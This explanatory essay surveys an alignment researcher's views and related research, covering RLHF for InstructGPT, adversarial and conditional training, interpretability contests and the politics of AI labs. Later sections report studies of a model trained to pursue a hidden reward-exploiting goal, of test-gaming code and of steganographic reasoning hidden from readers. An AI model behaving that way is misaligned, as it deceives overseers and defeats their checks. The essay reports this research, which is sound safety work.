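OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, whom it hired to write and judge answers. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. But customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the first prompts. The team took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used in training.

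The training had three steps. Suppose that the prompt asks for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

1. A contractor writes a good story, and GPT-3 learns to imitate it and other demonstrations like it. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model writes several stories, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
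3. The model from the first step writes new stories, the reward model gives each one a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgments.

The second step turns opinions into a number that an algorithm can maximise. Reward models usually do this by giving each answer a score $r$ and predicting the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

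$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is about 73%. Training then raises the score of the answer the contractor actually preferred relative to the other. Ranking four answers gives six such pairs to train on.

The third step used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that had trained OpenAI's robot hand and served as a baseline in Safety Gym. Here the policy was a language model, its action was a piece of text, and its reward came from the reward model. This single reward had to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so InstructGPT didn't test Ray's earlier proposal to learn a separate cost function from human feedback.

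### What the training changed

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which improve its answers, they still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, so the training affected their preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size did.

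InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They compared these models and InstructGPT with the model from the first training step. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27%. Differences between customers' requests and academic tasks may partly explain the gap. Generating text and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, and classification, a common academic task, made up 3.5%.

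InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very little of either. The team took this as a promising sign that the model had learned something general about following instructions.

These results depend more on opinion than the Codex scores do. A unit test checks what a program does, but a contractor choosing between two answers may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, the team also asked contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but the team called this experiment preliminary.

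Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged several limits:

- InstructGPT sometimes ignored instructions, made up facts, gave long hedging answers to simple questions or failed to notice that a question rested on a false premise.
- It learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense. The team had yet to study how it performed for wider groups of users or on questions where people disagree.
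- RLHF made the model worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

InstructGPT was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Ray is tenth of the 20 authors and isn't one of the nine marked as primary authors. The author list doesn't show which part of the project Ray worked on, but a comment Ray made on LessWrong suggests the work may have involved the data.

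### Ray's advice on building datasets

On 12 February 2022, Quintin Pope proposed an alignment dataset in a LessWrong post, *Idea*. Pope thought that InstructGPT's method might work for somewhat superhuman systems, but that the reward model would need examples of how such systems should behave. The dataset would describe situations in which an AI has superhuman abilities and rank its possible actions. For example, it would rank asking people what they want above misleading them about a plan. Because writing the examples could be dull, Pope suggested making it a forum game for volunteers.

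Ray replied, "I work on this sort of thing at OpenAI", and offered advice based on experience making datasets and using them in research. This is consistent with work on InstructGPT, but Ray didn't name the project.

Ray liked the idea but thought it sounded like a huge project, and recommended that the researchers start by building tiny versions themselves, so that almost every step would produce something useful. Ray also suggested switching early to paying people to write and label the data. Ray expected the first results to be imperfect and said it would take many rounds of feedback to make the instructions clear. Charitable funders had plenty of money for alignment research, so Ray advised Pope to hire and manage contractors instead of relying on volunteers.

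Ray also advised collecting data that researchers want to use right away, "not for some nebulous possible future research". This challenged the proposal, which Pope had justified by arguing that it would probably be too late to start once the need became clear. An advantage of Ray's approach is that researchers quickly find a dataset's faults when they use it.

Some of the advice was about getting more out of a small dataset. A model can generate more examples from those people have written, and filtering for the right kind of data is sometimes as good as having more data. Ray suggested submitting small test sets to BIG-bench, and thought clean benchmarks for one well-defined behaviour would be useful to academics and graduate students.

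Another commenter doubted that the dataset would solve the main problem, because people pretending to be a superintelligent AI would still invent situations very different from the ones it would face. Ray called datasets a useful part of "a portfolio approach to alignment research" and said they would help with some risks but not others. Datasets can also help researchers forecast progress, but only if progress is smooth, which Ray considered a good assumption in general but not always a safe one.

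## What has Ray argued about aligning AI and about the companies that build it?

Ray has mostly explained these views in short LessWrong posts and comments, often calling them disorganised or tentative. *All of A Ray's Comments + Replies* lists comments from newest to oldest, starting with the discussion of an August 2022 post, so they are from that summer or earlier. Ray's criticism of adversarial training is among the older comments, and a warning about company politics is among the newest.

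### Adversarial training and the knife example

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this with a language model that wrote stories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, Redwood trained the model on action-packed fan fiction and used a classifier, a second network, to catch passages in which someone got hurt. Redwood planned to collect thousands of examples that fooled the classifier, train it on those, and see whether anyone could still fool it.

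Ray was "pretty confident" that adversarial training wouldn't align a language model or anything else that might become generally intelligent. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid violence against people, such as "a person gets cut with a knife". The model still has to be able to write about cooking with a knife and cutting up food. If it knows what a knife does and what a person is, it can rebuild the banned idea from allowed ones. Ray thought it could do this even if the developer removed the original concept, which Ray doubted anyone could do efficiently.

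The argument assumes that the model can combine concepts, which Ray considered uncontroversial. Fifty tools, fifty ways of using them and fifty parts of the body make 125,000 combinations. No developer can collect an example of each, so the method works only if the model generalises from the examples it is given.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody was trying to remove a concept. He said the goal was a model that "never tries to deliberately kill everyone", although it would certainly know how. He described avoiding injuries in stories as an arbitrary practice task that Redwood had picked because it was fairly easy.

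This is a good answer to Ray's original argument. A model can understand violence without being violent, and Redwood's classifier had to understand injuries to recognise them. Ray then argued more narrowly that it is very hard to stop a language model from doing something it is already likely to do, and easier to train it to do that thing only in certain contexts. Ray called this a conjecture, thought it was probably testable, and admitted knowing little about adversarial training beyond Redwood's post.

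Filan (2022) interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, in *17*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Ziegler and colleagues reported their results in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The training made their classifier more reliable, but people could still break it in under an hour. Contractors needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new failure with the team's search tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it.

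In another post, Ray complained about years of research on tiny changes to a model's input that make it fail. Ray thought nearly all the claims that this work would help AI safety were wrong, and raised several problems with adversarial training:

- It mainly makes a model more capable, because it fixes errors the developers can already see and may leave only the invisible ones.
- It often needs a lot of computing power, so a company that uses it may fall behind its competitors.
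- Training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another, and may even create new weaknesses.

Ray called the last idea, that training adds weaknesses as well as removing them, "definitely a wild conjecture". Ray also thought that a strong enough attacker and varied enough examples might eventually make a model as robust as anyone wanted, and said that measuring how the number of weaknesses changes would be persuasive either way.

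### Conditional training

Ray preferred to let the model learn from all kinds of text, including violent text, with labels showing where each kind belongs. This is conditional training. The model learns the probability of a text given its label $c$, and its overall behaviour is the average over labels:

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{text}\mid c)$$

Suppose 80% of the training stories are labelled "nobody gets hurt", but 1% of those are mislabelled and contain an injury. The other 20% are correctly labelled "someone gets hurt". If a model that learned this perfectly chose the label itself, it would write about injuries in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%, of its stories. If the developer always supplied the "nobody gets hurt" label, the rate would be 1%. The model has still learned about injuries, and the accuracy of the labels limits how well it avoids them. Ray liked that developers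 could write these labels in ordinary language.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They compared five ways of using human preferences while a model is first learning from text, and conditional training gave the best balance between good behaviour and ability. It cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts meant to provoke such text. They did not compare it with adversarial training, so they tested only part of Ray's conjecture.

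Two 2025 papers on inoculation prompting provide more support. In this method, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts told it to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English without that instruction. Wichers and colleagues used the same method to stop a model from learning to write code that works only on the tests it has seen. The method seems to work because the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it as a general habit.

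A label or instruction is a weak safeguard against someone who can change it, because the model still has the knowledge to respond if a user asks for the dangerous context. Some researchers therefore try to remove the knowledge itself, but Ray doubted that this was practical.

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify which of its own outputs involved an unwanted concept, then made small changes to the network so that those outputs became less likely. They reported that the edited model scored close to chance on questions about the erased topics and lost little performance elsewhere. But *Discovering Concept Editing Algorithms with LLM Agents*, a paper on removing information from a network's internal signals, says current methods still struggle to remove a concept completely.

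Another option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological threats for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, for up to 10,000 training steps, and kept their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

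Ray had expected filtering to help more in fields such as virology than in software. The result fits what he expected for fields like virology but doesn't test what he expected for software. Filtering might help more in biology because dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that a filter can find, while an attack on a computer can use the same skills as ordinary programming.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat limiting a model's capabilities as a separate goal from aligning it. It groups the methods into filtering the training data, changing the training (such as with adversarial training), and checking the finished system's inputs and outputs. On that view, adversarial training can be useful even if it doesn't produce an aligned model. Ray also accepted it as part of a "broad and vast toolkit" for machine learning research.

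### Legibility from the start

*Two Graphs for why Agent Foundations is Important (according to me)* describes Ray's preferred long-term approach. Ray wanted systems to be legible, meaning designed so that people can understand their reasoning.

Ray sorted alignment strategies by what happens to a system's legibility as it develops. Some strategies permanently lose legibility and could produce an aligned system that nobody will ever understand. Many mainstream strategies first build an opaque system, then use interpretability research to try to understand it. Ray thought these were better but was still sceptical of them. Ray most favoured strategies that keep the system legible from the start, and thought too few people were working on them.

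To Ray, nearly all the existing work of that kind seemed to overlap with agent foundations, the theory of what agents are. *Agent foundations*, an account by a researcher in the field, places the field somewhere between science and mathematics. The researcher finds it hard to imagine how experiments would be relevant, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

Ray also valued the theory because an agent able to improve itself may end up very different from the one its developers built. Ray pictured possible agents as points on a hilly landscape. As an agent gets better at planning, it rolls downhill like a ball until it settles in a valley, and almost all the valleys are unaligned. Developers can't set the starting point exactly, so they need to know which slopes lead to the aligned valley.

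A toy version shows why the starting point matters. It repeatedly replaces a number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign. Starting from 0.01 gives 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and so on towards 1, while starting from −0.01 leads to −1. The two starting points are almost the same but are in different valleys. Ray hoped agent foundations would find the equivalent of the boundary at zero for real agents, but acknowledged that the picture wasn't rigorous.

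Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that a theory of agency wouldn't make a capable system legible. He argued that such a system needs a world-model, an internal picture of the world, and that because the world is complicated, this model would contain terabytes of unlabelled information, from the usual colour of tyres to ideas no human has had. Explaining some of it to us could be like explaining superstrings to someone in the 19th century.

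Ray replied that a world-model could be small if it could look things up, as a person does in a library. Ray conceded that restricting a system to legible reasoning would make it much less capable, but said this didn't prove legible AGI impossible. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. A strong proof that no generally intelligent agent can have a compact world-model would have changed Ray's mind. As an example of such an agent, Ray wrote, "I think of myself as a generally intelligent agent with a compact world model".

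Byrnes pointed out that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and stores things like how a friend sounds with a full mouth. The code that trains a language model can be short, but the network it produces is enormous. Byrnes also argued that an AI can't invent technology or do alignment research independently unless it finds patterns nobody has noticed before.

Byrnes had the stronger case. A system that looks things up still needs a lot of knowledge to understand what it reads. Today's most capable systems are also large trained networks, not compact designs that people can read. Ray's approach could still make parts of a system understandable to people, and Ray suggested a concrete way to begin.

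#### Hand-written functions

The suggestion was to build some human-written functions into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Researchers had already found that transformers learn reusable routines. One of these, an induction head, continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Alex Ray" has already appeared, the induction head helps the model predict "Ray" after the next "Alex".

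Ray proposed writing such routines in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Before training, researchers would put these routines into a small part of a new network and set up the rest as usual. After training, they would study how the network used the routines and whether it had changed them. They would then look for other routines the network had learned, write versions that people could understand, and repeat the process with a new network. If hand-written functions eventually made up the whole network, Ray thought it would probably be an "Ontologically Transparent Machine".

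Byrnes's objection applies here too. A routine for copying patterns is short, but a network also has to store an enormous number of facts. The first few rounds of Ray's loop could make useful parts of the network readable while leaving most of it unreadable.

Ray also wanted alignment researchers to try their methods on S4 models, a rival to transformers that might be easier to interpret. Ray admitted asking this might be hypocritical, since Ray had not done the work either. S4 models seemed unlikely to match transformers on short texts soon, but Ray thought it was generally much easier to make an approach more competitive than to make it more aligned.

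#### Getting a model to report what it knows

Ray also publicly worked through a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might fool the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the camera image looks fine, and the problem is to get the AI to report this.

Ray suggested having two AI advisers argue before a human judge, one for approving the vault's actions and the other against. Mark Xu, who was working on the problem, replied that the problem also includes knowledge too tangled for a debate to bring out, and that the AI should accurately answer every question people know how to ask. Ray acknowledged misunderstanding this and described Ray's own research agenda as "basically about making a not-obfuscated model".

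In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), Ray raised the possibility that a model's written reasoning could contain information hidden from human readers.

### Interpretability contests

Newcomers to interpretability can easily mistake noise for a discovery, because they don't know whether the thing they're looking for exists. Ray proposed contests in which organisers plant a known feature in a model and give prizes for finding it. Editing tools were already good at planting features. One of them, ROME, could make a model predict that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Ray had noticed that such edits usually make a model worse in some specific way, which is useful in a puzzle even though it is a drawback in a product.

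Ray's simplest version was to edit a model, post it online and offer a prize for a good write-up. Another version was a "capture the flag" contest like those at security conferences, which might also draw security experts into AI safety.

Ray's idea for a regular league borrowed a rule from the board game *Dixit*. Groups would take turns setting a puzzle, and the setter would score highest if exactly one other group solved it. The setter would earn nothing if everyone or no one solved it, which would encourage groups to set puzzles that were hard but solvable.

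Others have since run similar contests. *capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* uses transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and scores entries automatically. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* appears monthly, and one puzzle uses a small network that counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten. In these contests the organisers know what they trained the network to do, so they can check answers, but they haven't hidden a defect in an otherwise normal model. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* held its main phase from July to October 2026.

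*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Ray's idea. The researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the reward models used to train it. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could use the model but couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data, did not.

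That is a harder and more realistic test than moving the Eiffel Tower. It also shows that a contest can measure how much access an investigator needs. A goal that researchers plant may still be easier to find than one that develops by accident, so success in a contest doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary model.

### Theorem provers

Ray expected that an AI limited to proving theorems would be less useful than a general scientific AI, but more likely to be beneficial and less likely to cause a catastrophe. Ray hoped it could help verify software and cryptography, and so contribute to a world where defenders usually beat attackers in information security.

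Ramana Kumar replied that someone would still have to decide what the software should do. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Ray agreed that better verification wouldn't be enough on its own.

Ray's optimism also depended on theorem provers staying narrow. At the time, they were closer to "AlphaGo on steriods", a system that searches for good moves, than to a system that could read and understand all of mathematics. If they moved towards the second kind, Ray would consider them no more promising than AI research in general.

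They have probably moved that way. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was still a specialised system that searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Proofs that a computer can check suit the verification work Ray had in mind, but the 2025 results came from the broader kind of system that would make Ray less optimistic.

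### Moral mazes

Ray's favourite management book is *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of how managers behaved in large organisations in the early 1980s. Ray uses "moral maze" to mean a company ruled by internal politics. Ray thought basically every company eventually becomes one, and that a company claiming to be an exception should have to provide very strong evidence.

Ray therefore expected a moral maze to decide when and how to deploy AGI. A safety plan that needs everyone in the company to understand the risks thoroughly "will almost certainly fail", Ray argued, because only strategies that work inside a moral maze will work. Ray didn't give examples of strategies that would work inside one.

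Ivan Vendrov replied that founder-run companies might be different. He thought a moral maze probably couldn't have produced Facebook's turn towards the "metaverse", so Mark Zuckerberg's beliefs about AI safety might matter more than the company's office politics.

Ray agreed that founders were a partial exception, since everyone else at the top of a large technology company got there by climbing through the maze. Ray therefore thought it was "probably weakly better" for alignment if founders stayed in charge longer, and even at Facebook would slightly prefer the founder to a typical replacement. But Ray didn't accept that a founder's presence showed a company wasn't a maze, and didn't rule out that a maze could have made the metaverse decision.

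Vendrov clarified that such companies are mazes for ordinary employees, while founders have enough authority to act independently. But if AGI arrived through many small product changes, no single decision might reach the founder. Ray added that the maze also affects the information leaders receive.

That last point weakens the case for founders, because a founder with good intentions can still make a bad decision if managers hide problems. Ray's argument also relies heavily on one old book, which Ray wished someone would update. The argument is a reasonable warning about large companies, but it doesn't establish how a particular AI company will behave.

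### A security dilemma between labs

Ray also compared AI companies with rival countries, but stressed that the idea was tentative and that Ray had studied the subject only lightly. In a security dilemma, a country arms itself for defence, its neighbours feel threatened and arm themselves too, and everyone ends up less safe. *Security Dilemma* traces the standard analysis to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. That analysis depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

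Ray replaced attack and defence with capabilities and safety. Applying Jervis's analysis to AI labs gives four cases:

| | Outsiders can't tell safety investment from capabilities investment | Outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities have the advantage | Doubly dangerous | No dilemma, because cautious labs can identify a reckless one and respond, but it may still race ahead |
| Safety has the advantage | A dilemma, but labs may be able to avoid conflict | Doubly stable |

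Ray believed the world was in the "doubly dangerous" case. Ray was most interested in why outsiders can't tell the two kinds of investment apart, and suggested that labs may use very similar methods and experiments for both. Missile interceptors pose a similar problem because a country can also use them to attack. InstructGPT, which Ray helped build, is an example from AI, since the same training made the model less likely to invent facts and more useful to customers.

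OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, early access to models so it could test them for dangerous abilities.

When evaluators publish their results, they can reveal problems that a lab's competitors would otherwise never hear about. That makes it harder for a lab to exaggerate how careful it is.

But testing a model doesn't show how much the lab spends on safety, and much of the research would still serve both purposes. Outside access also doesn't stop a lab from gaining an advantage by building more capable models first. Ray's diagnosis therefore still mostly holds, although outsiders can now check some of the labs' safety claims.
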